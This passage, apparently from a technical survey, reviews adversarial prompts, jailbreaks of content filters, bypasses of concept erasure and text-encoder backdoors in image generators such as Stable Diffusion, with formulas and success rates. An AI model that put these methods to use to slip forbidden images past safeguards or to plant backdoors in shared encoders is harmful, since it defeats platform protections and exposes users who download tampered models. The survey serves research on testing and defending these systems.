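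They also tried to remove one chosen object and leave the rest of the picture alone. To remove "a young man", they had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending in "and a young man" and compared each sentence's embedding with and without those words. They kept only the embedding entries that shifted in the same direction in all ten pairs, and minimised the similarity over those entries. Across their prompts, the similarity between the pictures and the target object fell from 0.229 to 0.186. The evidence that the rest of the picture survived is weaker, because it consists only of examples.

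### A stronger search, with more freedom

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used the same cosine objective but allowed more changes, altering three characters inside the prompt and adding three at the end. On prompts of the form "A photo of [object]", it reduced the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.149. On long prompts, the score fell only from 0.318 to 0.253, probably because the remaining words still described much of the scene.

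Nearly all of the drop in score came from the changes inside the prompt. On the short prompts, these changes alone lowered the score to 0.163, while adding three characters alone lowered it only to 0.259. A short prompt contains little besides the object's name, so the search can garble the name itself, as in one example where "bicycle" became "bic)cle". This is a weakness if a reader would still recognise the word, but it is less surprising than the bicycle disappearing from the image when its name is intact.

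Xia and colleagues show that an attacker can do great damage through Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder. They conclude that the model's fragility comes from the encoder, but they didn't search for weaknesses in the image generator, so their results don't rule them out.

### Searching with an image classifier

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, judged the picture itself. Their search looks for a prompt whose picture a CLIP-based classifier fails to recognise as the named object. It minimises

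max(0, h(y) − h(best other) + κ)

where h(y) is the classifier's score for the right object, h(best other) is its highest score for any other object, and κ is a margin, which they set at 30. If a picture scores 25 for "mountain" and 20 for the next-best label, the result is 25 − 20 + 30 = 35. It reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by 30.

The search could replace words or add new ones, but it had to keep the noun that named the object. It also favoured fluent sentences with a meaning close to the original. Words are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually, so Du and colleagues represented each choice as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, adjusted the weights with gradients from the whole image model, and then drew actual words from the result. This requires access to the generator's parameters and far more computation than a search on the text encoder.

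They tested the search on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On short prompts it succeeded for 91.1% of the classes, compared with 79.2% for random changes. The search helped much more on long prompts, where it succeeded for 81.2% of the classes, compared with 41.4% for random changes. Without the two limits, success on long prompts rose to 91.3%, but the altered prompts were much less like the originals.

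These rates probably overstate the damage. Du and colleagues do not report a failure rate for unaltered prompts, and the classifier can mislabel images even without an attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that an ordinary CLIP model correctly classified only 76.4% of ImageNet photographs.

The classifier can also mark a correct picture as a failure. When the search changed "a photo of a bat" to "a photo of a bat and a ball", Stable Diffusion drew a baseball bat. Most people would draw the same, but the attack counted as a success because the original label was the animal. Similarly, adding "traitor" to a prompt about a warthog produced a military vehicle, perhaps because "Warthog" is also the nickname of an American attack aircraft.

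Other cases are clearer errors. The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. To find out why, Du and colleagues had the model start drawing a salmon, then switched the prompt to "feather" at an early denoising step. The model continued from the salmon's outline and produced much the same picture. When they switched to "magician" instead, the two subjects did not blend. They concluded that objects with similar rough shapes can merge. They also found that one object can keep another out of the picture if its outline forms sooner. For example, replacing "peak" with "peafowl" in a description of a mountain made the mountain disappear. Word order also mattered, even in simple lists such as a cat, a pistol and clogs.

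The cosine objective takes little compute and tests the encoder directly, but a low similarity doesn't guarantee a wrong picture. It also misses problems like the salmon-shaped feather if they arise during denoising. The classifier can detect a failure anywhere in the pipeline, but only if it affects whether the classifier recognises the main object. It would probably miss a bicycle of the wrong colour. With the cosine objective, Zhuang and colleagues found noise that no user would type, whereas Du and colleagues, using the classifier, mostly found combinations of ordinary words that someone might use innocently.

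### When a prompt works on another model

An embedding depends only on the text and the encoder. If two models share an encoder, a string that shifts the embedding of "bicycle" in one shifts it identically in the other, though the resulting images may differ. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 both use the text encoder of the same CLIP model. SDXL uses that encoder alongside a larger one, so a string that works against the shared encoder may not work against the larger one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore attacked SDXL by looking for changes that lowered the average similarity across both encoders.

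Prompts made of real words can transfer between models that don't share an encoder, because a word like "bat" is ambiguous for any model trained on English captions. Du and colleagues show pictures of their prompts also working on DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, but they give no success rates.

Invented words sometimes transfer between models as well. Millière tried several on DALL·E mini, an open model whose design, tokenizer and training data differ from DALL·E 2's. "Maripofarterling" produced butterflies in both models, but "farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL·E 2 and mushrooms in DALL·E mini. Millière speculates that larger models may be more susceptible because they learn firmer associations across languages, but these two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether size is the cause.

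Encoders have changed since then. FLUX-2-dev, an open model released in 2025, encodes prompts with a large language model. There is no particular reason to expect a noise string that exploits a quirk of CLIP to work on it, and with a closed commercial system the attacker has no access to the encoder needed for the search. The search studies do not test whether their attacks work on such systems. Xia and colleagues call their attack transferable, but as late as November 2025 they ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

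### When the words on a sign change the scene

Newer models understand instructions better and draw text far more accurately, but this has created a different problem, in which words meant only to be drawn as text can affect the rest of the image. If a user asks for a bus station with a sign that reads "A brown leather suitcase by the door", the model should draw those words only on the sign, but a suitcase may appear in the station. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, call this rendered-text semantic leakage. It happens because the words for the sign are in the same prompt as the description of the scene, and the model can treat them as part of that description.

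To measure the leak, Li and colleagues first had to hide the sign, since an automatic judge could otherwise read it. Text-recognition software located the lettering, and a program blurred it, then covered it with a block of plain colour if it was still legible. They then used CLIP to compare the rest of the picture with the words on the sign, and subtracted the average similarity for two control pictures. The controls showed the same scene with different lettering, a meaningless word in one and neutral text in the other. If the similarity were 0.26 for the test picture and 0.20 and 0.18 for the controls, the leak would be 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07. The average leak for the six systems they tested ranged from 0.052 to 0.078.

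A positive value shows that the words affected the scene, but not whether the suitcase appeared. To measure whether requested content appeared, Li and colleagues defined 60 goals, such as adding a dog, giving someone a red jacket or turning the whole picture into a watercolour. They put each goal only in the text to be drawn, using three wordings and two scenes per wording. A visual question-answering model then scored the masked picture from 0 to 1 for whether the goal had appeared. A score above 0.5 counted as a leak, and no control picture passed this threshold. When people checked the results, they confirmed 97% of the leaks the model detected, and the model had detected 82% of the leaks they saw.

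| System | Requested words legible in the picture | Average leak score | Goals that leaked in at least one of six pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 55.6% | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 57.3% | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 73.7% | 0.379 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 74.0% | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 92.1% | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano-Banana-2 (Google) | 94.3% | 0.669 | 98.3% |

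The last column matters most for deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. The average score is closer to what an ordinary user would see, and even that is high for several systems. Objects, colours and settings leaked more readily than exact object counts.

In the two commercial systems, the key word was legible in 92% of the strong leaks, so poor lettering cannot explain all the changes to the scene. In the four open models, strong leaks often came with misspelt or missing words, as if the model had drawn the suitcase instead of writing "suitcase".

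Not every leak is an error, though. One example asks for a documentary shot with a subtitle about a drone flying over mountains. Subtitles often refer to what is on the screen, so a human artist might reasonably include the drone. Leaks were also stronger when the scene suited the text. The clearest failures occur when the text has no natural connection to the scene, or when the model treats it as an instruction. For example, when the text for a scoreboard was an instruction to put a yellow safety helmet on someone, the model generated a person wearing one. Text meant for a sign can also get unwanted content past safeguards that would catch a direct request.

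Li and colleagues tried to reduce the leak in FLUX-2-dev. They had noticed that the scene takes shape before the letters become legible, so they suppressed selected parts of the lettering's embedding for the first 20 denoising steps, then restored them so that the model could still draw the words. On 120 prompts that hid unwanted content in the text to be drawn, the leak rate fell from 97.5% to 65.0%, and the lettering stayed as accurate as before. On ordinary prompts, the method made the lettering somewhat worse. In a test where many pictures contained several pieces of text, the share of legible words fell from 93.7% to 86.7%. Li and colleagues describe the method as preliminary. It requires access to the model's internals, so only a developer or someone running an open model could apply it.

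## Prompts that get past content safeguards

A jailbreak of an image system is an adversarial prompt that produces content the safeguards should block. The prompt has to get past every safeguard, and the image still has to show the forbidden content. A string of random characters may pass a filter, but it is not a jailbreak if the resulting image is harmless.

Disguising a request makes it harder for a filter to detect, but it may also stop the image generator from producing the requested image. Attackers therefore look for wordings that get past the safeguard and still produce that image.

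### The T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared many safeguards on the same prompts. They drew on the usage policies of four image platforms and three technology companies to define six categories of risk: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. They split these into 14 subcategories and collected 12,251 prompts. After a language model rewrote the prompts in clearer English, they removed near-duplicates and prompts that failed to produce the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which left 6,432.

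The main measure is the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two generated images shows the risky content. A model that processes both text and images judges each image using a written description of what to look for. It correctly identified 91.8% of risky images.

Across eight open models, the average risk ratio ranged from 0.774 for PixArt-alpha to 0.923 for Stable Diffusion 3. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX (0.889) scored high partly because the researchers kept prompts that worked on those two models. The prompts are also plain requests, so the ratios measure how readily the models draw forbidden content when asked, rather than how well they resist attack.

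Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then added four filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time and then all together. The table gives the remaining risk ratio, both as an average over the 14 subcategories and individually for three of them.

| Filter | What it inspects | Average | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.790 | 0.976 | 0.676 | 0.737 |
| Word list | Prompt | 0.119 | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
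| NSFW-T | Prompt | 0.170 | 0.013 | 0.261 | 0.627 |
| NSFW-I | Picture | 0.662 | 0.172 | 0.670 | 0.737 |
| Q16 | Picture | 0.510 | 0.834 | 0.180 | 0.720 |
| All four | Both | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.112 | 0.023 |

### Word lists and prompt classifiers

A word-list filter checks a prompt against a list of banned words. It ignores meaning, so it misses synonyms, misspellings and invented words. It also blocks harmless prompts. For example, a filter that bans "blood" rejects a request for a blood orange.

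The word list was the best single filter in the table, but the test conditions favoured it. Existing lists covered too few of the risks, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote a new one for their own categories. The rewritten prompts also stated their content clearly. The comparison covers only risky prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts the list would reject.

A prompt classifier, such as NSFW-T, is a network trained on labelled examples to judge a prompt's wording as a whole. It can recognise synonyms missing from a word list, but it has no information about what the generator will draw. Its measured performance depends heavily on the test. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, NSFW-T cut the risk ratio for explicit pornography from 0.976 to 0.013. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same classifier at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless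 prompts. Across six collections of nudity prompts, many disguised by attacks, it detected only 11% to 46%.

Two of the five attack strategies in T2I-RiskyPrompt replace risky words with invented strings that the text encoder maps to a similar meaning. One of these, MMA, often got past the word list but did worse than any other attack against NSFW-T, which could still detect the meaning. The other three strategies use a language model to rewrite the request, for example as a metaphor. They were more successful against NSFW-T because the new wording only implies the forbidden content. Combining all four filters made the attacks less successful but did not stop them.

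### Checking or changing the embedding

A safeguard can also inspect the embedding that the text encoder produces. Latent Guard checks it for harmful concepts. GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the embedding back into ordinary words, which can reveal what an invented string stands for.

In tests by Li, Wu and colleagues, again at a 5% false-alarm rate, GuardT2I detected about 84% of the nudity prompts from one attack but only about 25% of the violent prompts from the same attack. Averaged over both kinds of content, each of these two filters detected roughly 40% to 43% of unsafe prompts. Both filters run before generation starts, so they cannot account for the random starting noise, which can determine whether a prompt produces a harmless or harmful picture.

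Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, changed the encoder instead of adding a check. They fine-tuned it on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts to minimise

L = Lᵤ − λ · Lₑ

Lᵤ is the average distance between the old and new embeddings of safe prompts, so a low value means these prompts still work as before. Lₑ measures how far the embeddings of unsafe prompts have turned from their old direction. It is highest when the old and new embeddings are at right angles (cosine similarity 0). The weight λ, set at 0.2, balances the two goals. The image generator is unchanged, but it no longer receives an embedding that leads to the forbidden picture.

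Hu and colleagues rotated the embeddings because direction proved more important than length. In one experiment, rotating an embedding removed 99.3% of the nudity from the resulting pictures, while changing its length by the same amount removed only 35.7%.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found by an average of at least 98.7% on four collections of ordinary unsafe prompts, and at least 98.4% on prompts from three attacks. It also changed the pictures for safe prompts less than six rival methods did. The FID between pictures from the original and modified models was at most 32.4, compared with at least 47.2 for every rival. The study covered only sexual content.

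One of the three attacks adapted to the defence by querying the protected model and refining each prompt according to the response, but SafeText still removed 98.4% of the nudity. The other two searched against a substitute encoder, so they did not target the encoder that SafeText had altered. Hu and colleagues leave designing stronger attacks on SafeText to future work. Anyone who runs an open model can restore the original encoder, so the method is mainly useful to a company that hosts the model itself.

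### Steering the picture during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion, an early steering method, extends classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the network also predicts the noise for a description of unsafe content, and the system subtracts a safety term based on that prediction. The term applies only where the picture is moving towards the unsafe content. The strength of the steering is hard to set. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that weak steering fails to remove the content, while strong steering also suppresses harmless features and spoils the picture. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, the method reduced the risk ratio for violence from 0.742 to 0.179, but for pornography only from 0.976 to 0.874.

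Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to steer only when necessary. They wrote 2,300 pairs of prompts, each describing nearly the same scene in a harmless and a harmful version. From the model's internal activations on these pairs, they estimated the region in which unsafe activations lie. They also trained a small network, T, to turn an unsafe activation into its safe counterpart. During generation, the system replaces the activation z in selected layers with

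z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average of z over the whole picture and α is the strength of the steering. The gate C equals 1 inside the unsafe region and 0 outside it, where z′ equals z and the picture does not change. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report much less harmful output without the damage that constant steering does to harmless pictures. But the gate would stay closed if an attacker found a prompt that led to a harmful picture through activations outside the unsafe region.

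*AEGIS* (2026) describes a test of that kind on another steering defence, which acts on a few attention heads in the network that bring unsafe meaning into the picture. With white-box access and knowledge of how the defence worked, the attacker searched for prompts that would keep activity in those heads low. The search partly succeeded, but the pictures did not become unsafe. This is better evidence than a test on old attack prompts, but it covers only one way to exploit knowledge of the defence.

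### Using the guidance signal to stop generation

Li, Wu and colleagues use guidance to detect unsafe requests and leave the picture alone. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt at every step, and their method, CSTI, reads the activations of one middle layer in both runs. The difference between them,

Dₜ = Hₜ(prompt) − Hₜ(empty prompt),

shows how the prompt is influencing the picture at step t.

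For each channel of the layer, CSTI calculates the average of this difference across the picture and its root mean square, which measures its size regardless of sign. If the differences at four positions were 1, −1, 1 and −1, the average would be 0 and miss the strong response, but the root mean square would be 1. CSTI collects these values at steps 5, 10 and 15 out of 50, compresses them to 128 numbers and combines those into a score using a weighted sum. If the score is unusually high compared with those of 200 harmless prompts, generation stops at step 15. Otherwise it continues unchanged.

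Each detector learned from 144 examples of the forbidden content and 256 harmless ones, none of them attack prompts. At a 5% false alarm rate, CSTI detected an average of 92.4% to 95.8% of unsafe prompts, depending on which of five image generators it monitored. For pictures it stopped, it also cut the time spent by 61% to 72%.

A false-alarm rate of 5% can still be a serious problem. If 1% of the prompts on a service were unsafe, 10,000 prompts would include 100 unsafe ones. CSTI would stop about 95 of them, but also about 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Even after some adaptation to harmless prompts that closely resembled unsafe ones, CSTI wrongly stopped 5.3% of them with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

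CSTI needs a separate detector for each generator and kind of content, and Li, Wu and colleagues built detectors only for nudity and violence. They tested these detectors on fixed collections of attack prompts, whose creators were not trying to evade CSTI. An attacker with the weights could search for prompts that keep the score low, which is easy because the score is a weighted sum. The detection rates may therefore be lower against such an attacker.

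### Why concept erasure often hides content

Concept erasure changes a trained model, usually its image generator, so that it stops drawing a chosen kind of content. A widely used method, ESD, trains the network to predict this noise when the prompt names the concept c:

ε₀(z, ∅, t) − η · (ε₀(z, c, t) − ε₀(z, ∅, t))

Here ε₀ is the original model's prediction, ∅ is an empty prompt and η sets the strength. If the original model predicted 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.3 for the concept, the new target with η = 1 would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the word now pushes the picture away from the concept.

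Erasure training changes how a model responds to a particular prompt, but other prompts may still produce the same image. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many erasure methods as redirecting generation for prompts related to the target concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that differently worded prompts with a related meaning can bring the concept back.

In *AEGIS* (an erasure method unrelated to the steering defence of that name), Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD had erased nudity from it. On a set of test prompts, the model still produced nudity in 20.4% of cases without an attack and in 76.1% under attack. Erasing the concept through one word had strongly changed the predicted noise for that word and a close synonym, but had little effect on the noise for three other related words.

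Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from removal, where it has become unlikely to draw the concept at all. They tested several erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the erased concept under four conditions. For the learned embedding, they trained the numbers that represent a made-up word at the text encoder's input, rather than searching for existing words. For the half-finished picture, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased ran the rest. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still draw.

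| Method | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned embedding | Half-finished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all five methods appear to block the concept. With a learned embedding, models using the first three methods produced the concept in most pictures. The two methods that resisted best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The test with a half-finished picture is weaker evidence that the methods can be bypassed, because that picture already contains traces of the concept.

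Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tried to restore erased concepts by changing the model's internal activations. They recorded how the original model's activations differed between prompts such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to pick a few dozen relevant features. They then added the resulting pattern to the erased model's activations while it generated images of new scenes. The concept returned often enough to meet their criterion in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. The count was 26 of 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for art styles and copyrighted characters and logos.

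That total combines the better result from two ways of choosing layers, and some test scenes had already influenced the design. In a fresh test on cats with one erasure method, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the added pattern and in none with a random pattern. This result fell short of the criterion. The added pattern also comes from the original model, so it may itself supply some of the missing information. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the erased model retains.

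Attacks that use learned embeddings or changed activations require access to the model's weights, so they mainly threaten open models. Users of a hosted service are limited to prompts, but prompts alone brought the erased concept back in about a quarter of the images from models edited with UCE.

Erasing several kinds of content at once is harder still. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, the method MACE reduced the risk ratio to 0.011 for violence and 0.190 for pornography, but the CLIP score fell from 30.97 to 25.08. Another method, TRCE, reduced the risk ratio for pornography to 0.032 and kept the CLIP score at 30.48, but the ratio for illegal activities remained at 0.401. Two of the nine defences made the model unusable when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried them on copyrighted and political content.

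### Adversarial training of erased models

One response is to include attacks in the erasure training. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched for an altered prompt that brought the concept back, trained the model to erase the concept for that prompt too, and then repeated both steps on the updated model.

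Adding this procedure to ESD reduced the attack success rate for nudity from 73.2% to 43.5%, but it also raised the FID from 18.2 to 26.5. The original model's FID was 16.7. Forcing the model to change its response to many nearby prompts also changed how it drew ordinary scenes.

To limit the damage, they added a loss term that keeps the predicted noise for a set of ordinary prompts close to that of the original model. They also trained the text encoder instead of the image generator, which gave a better balance between robustness and quality. When Li, Li and colleagues applied the method to the image generator, to match the other methods in their comparison, the FID was 19.3 but the attack success rate was 64.8%. The extra term had preserved quality but removed much of the protection.

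Li, Li and colleagues also changed the target of the erasure. Their method searches for an embedding near the centre of a group of related words and trains the model to move away from it, so that the erasure affects the whole group. It also weakens any part of a training update that conflicts with keeping the weights close to the original. The same attack succeeded against this method in 8.5% of cases, and the FID was 17.4. An older method, SalUn, came close on attack success, at 11.3%, but its FID was 33.6. The trade-off is therefore less severe than the first experiments suggested. The test was fairly demanding because the attacks searched for prompts against the erased model itself. However, it did not include the learned embeddings and changed activations that exposed weaknesses in other methods.

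### Checks on the finished picture

An output classifier inspects the picture, so disguising the prompt doesn't help unless it also changes what the picture shows. But the classifier has to recognise forbidden content in every visual form, and existing classifiers tend to specialise. NSFW-I detected most pornography but had almost no effect on other risks. Q16 detected much of the violence and missed most of the pornography. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, all five attack strategies did better against these two filters than against the prompt filters.

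Some pictures are harmful only to people who know what a gesture or symbol means in a particular culture. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for such scenes in six regions, with each symbol or practice traced to at least two documented sources. A language model rated the harmfulness of the scenes on a ten-point scale, first without cultural context and then in the role of an expert on the region. The ratings without context were 0.82 points lower. On prompts whose harm is obvious anywhere, the two ratings were about the same.

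Jang and colleagues found a similar gap in moderation systems already in use. They used simulated experts, but native speakers from each region confirmed that the prompts were harmful there. An attacker would not need to disguise such a prompt, because most filters would treat it as a description of an ordinary scene.

### Why extra layers can add little protection

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful prompts. If their failures were independent, both would miss 10% of 10%, or 10 in every 1,000 harmful prompts. If they missed the same prompts, 100 would get through, and the second filter would add nothing.

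The results from T2I-RiskyPrompt allow a similar calculation with four filters. Without any filter, the average risk ratio was 0.790. The word list lowered it to 0.119, so about 15% of the risky prompts got past (0.119 / 0.790). The corresponding shares were 22% for NSFW-T, 84% for NSFW-I and 65% for Q16. If the four failed independently, the remaining risk ratio would be

0.790 × 0.15 × 0.22 × 0.84 × 0.65 ≈ 0.014

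or 14 prompts in 1,000. The measured ratio with all four was 0.089, or 89 in 1,000, more than six times as many.

Part of the gap arises because some categories are difficult for every filter, but a gap also appears within a single category. For pictures of political figures, the calculation predicts a ratio of about 0.049, but the actual ratio was 0.177 with all four filters together, almost the same as the 0.178 with the word list alone. For explicit pornography, the filters missed different prompts. The ratio was 0.021 with the word list and 0.013 with NSFW-T, but nothing got past all four filters.

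These figures come from prompts that nobody had designed to evade the filters. An attacker who tests prompts against the whole system keeps only those that every layer misses, so how much the layers' failures overlap matters more than any single layer's failure rate.

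## Backdoors in the text encoder

An attacker can also tamper with the model itself by adding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen result when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger can be a character, a word or a meaning. The model must behave normally when the trigger is absent, or users would soon notice that something was wrong.

The text encoder is a convenient place for a backdoor because its embedding guides every denoising step and users of open models can swap one encoder for another.

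### How a tampered encoder reaches a user

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, introduced the first backdoor attacks on the text encoder of an image model. The title refers to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In their main example, the prompt "A boat on a lake" normally produces images of boats, but replacing a Latin o with a Cyrillic one makes the model produce images of Astley instead.

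In this threat model, the attacker downloads a clean encoder, tampers with it and shares the result, perhaps from a web address that closely resembles the original or through a malicious code repository. Many people set up image models by copying code from online tutorials, so they may not check where the code gets the encoder. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and a collection of ordinary English captions, but doesn't need to know anything about the victim's system or the encoder's original training data. People tend to use a downloaded encoder as it is, so the backdoor usually doesn't have to survive further training.

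The trigger still has to get into the prompt, for example through a prompt-improvement tool or a prompt copied from someone else. It can also be a common word that users type anyway.

*TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of such attacks, reports that the three most popular text encoders on Civitai, a site for sharing image models and add-ons, had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads. These counts give some idea of how many people download encoders from strangers and might be exposed, but they aren't evidence that anyone has tampered with one. The paper also cites earlier work that found a probable backdoor in a model on Hugging Face with over 33,000 downloads in a month. That model classifies toxic comments and doesn't generate images, but its users got it in the same way.

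### Training a copy of the encoder

Struppek and colleagues use the same arrangement as homoglyph unlearning, with a frozen clean encoder (E) as the teacher and a copy (E′) as the student. Here, the student becomes the tampered encoder, and the training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_utility = −avg cos(E(w), E′(w))

L_backdoor = −avg cos(E(target), E′(v with trigger))

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

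The utility loss uses ordinary captions w and is lowest when the student's embeddings match the teacher's. The backdoor loss uses captions v with the trigger inserted and is lowest when the student's embeddings of them match the teacher's embedding of the attacker's target text. The weight β balances the two losses.

A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the losses interact. Suppose the teacher places "a boat on a lake" at (1, 0) and the target, "a bird in a tree", at (0, 1). Before training, the student also places the clean prompt at (1, 0), but it places the triggered prompt at (0.8, 0.6) because the Cyrillic o shifts the embedding. All these embeddings have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product. The student's embedding of the clean prompt matches the teacher's, so the utility loss is −1. The similarity between the triggered prompt and the target is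 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the backdoor loss is −0.6. With β = 1, the total loss is −1.6.

After some training, the student might place the triggered prompt at (0.28, 0.96) and the clean one at (0.96, 0.28). The triggered prompt is now almost at the target, and the clean prompt has moved only slightly. Both similarities are now 0.96, so the total loss falls to −1.92. If the student instead placed every prompt at (0, 1), the backdoor loss would reach its minimum of −1, but the utility loss would rise to 0. The total loss would then be −1, which is worse than before training.

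To replace the whole picture, the attacker uses the same target text for every caption. To change only one attribute, the attacker uses the caption itself as the target, but replaces the word that contains the trigger with the attribute. For example, if the trigger is in the word "on", the target for "a boat on a lake" might be "a boat black and white photo a lake". This is ungrammatical, but the teacher's embedding of it still combines the scene with the style.

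### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Struppek and colleagues tested the method on the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the rest of the model unchanged. Inserting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. The table compares the clean encoder with encoders containing one backdoor that replaces the whole picture, and with encoders trained on the backdoor loss alone.

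| Measure | Clean | Backdoor, both losses | Backdoor loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered prompts to the target | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of clean prompts to their original embeddings | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| FID | 17.05 | 17.54 | 155.49 |
| Accuracy on an image-recognition test | 69.8% | 69.2% | 2.2% |

When trained with both losses, the encoder was almost as good as the original on every general measure. Removing the utility loss made the backdoor slightly stronger but left the encoder useless for anything else, which any user would have noticed.

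The pictures also matched the attacker's target text well. Their average CLIP score against it was 30.8, compared with 30.3 when the clean model received the target text directly. The small difference means little, since the first average covers only five target texts and the second covers 35, but the backdoor seems to work about as well as giving the clean model the target text.

Struppek and colleagues did not report a success rate, because they thought a single rate could not describe the behaviour of such a model well. In later studies, Li and colleagues found that the method succeeded in 90.35% of cases when swapping one object for another in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Chen and colleagues found a 98% success rate for replacing the whole scene in the same model.

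One encoder can contain many backdoors, each with its own trigger. With 32 backdoors that each replaced the whole picture, the triggered embeddings were somewhat further from their targets, but sample pictures still showed the right content. Adding more backdoors hardly affected those that changed an attribute. Emojis and ordinary words also worked as triggers. Struppek and colleagues used the word "male" as a trigger to add a chosen attribute to pictures of men without changing the rest of the scene. A bias of this kind could be much harder to notice than a backdoor that replaces the whole picture.

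They also report that parts of the original scene sometimes remained in the picture, particularly when the trigger was in an extra keyword rather than in the main description. They sometimes had to replace more than one character to remove all traces of the original prompt. Some attributes did not appear on people with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities. They tested only one encoder and one image model, though they expected others to be similarly vulnerable.

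### When other systems use the same encoder

CLIP also helps search engines find pictures that match a text. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search tool without further changes. They searched 32 times for an oil painting of a boat on a lake, each time with a different trigger character, and the tool returned pictures close to the attacker's targets.

In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) studied this risk more systematically. They trained a backdoor into the text encoder of a small CLIP model so that adding a trigger to a text about a car would make it behave like a text about an aeroplane. This worked in 99.1% of cases. The backdoor had almost no effect when a system used only CLIP's image encoder, which they had not altered.

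Some systems generate several pictures for a prompt and use CLIP to select the one that matches best. In one test, Xiang and colleagues used a clean generator and replaced only the CLIP model that made the selection with a backdoored one. The trigger raised by 75 percentage points the share of cases in which the attacker's target ranked first. The selector could only promote a picture that was already among the candidates, so the result depends on what the generator produces. Still, a company that trusts its generator could be vulnerable through a CLIP model that it uses only for ranking.

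### Making an encoder ignore unwanted words

A developer can use the same training to make a model safer. The unwanted word becomes the trigger, and the target is a harmless text or no text. Struppek and colleagues mapped several words related to nudity to an empty string, so that the encoder encoded prompts as if those words were missing.

The method covers only the words the developer lists. Struppek and colleagues note that a prompt about someone taking a shower might still lead to a nude picture, because it implies nudity without naming it. As with SafeText, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can restore the original encoder.

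*Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to people's names. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, so it associates many names with faces. An attacker can exploit this by giving CLIP photographs of a person and a list of possible names. If CLIP picks the right name, the person's pictures were probably in the training data. To prevent this attack, Hintersdorf and colleagues trained the text encoder to treat each protected name as the word "human".

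The researchers selected people for whom the attack had worked, so its success rate before the change was 100%. After the change it was zero, even with 64 names removed at once. The encoder's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell by less than one percentage point. When they put a modified encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompts that named the actor Adam Sandler no longer produced his likeness.

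Changing the weights avoids publishing a list of the protected names. A simple filter could delete the same names from every prompt, but anyone who distributed the model would have to include the list, which would reveal who had asked for protection. As in the nudity example, however, another way of referring to the person may still work after the weights are changed. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger.

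### Do several text encoders protect a model?

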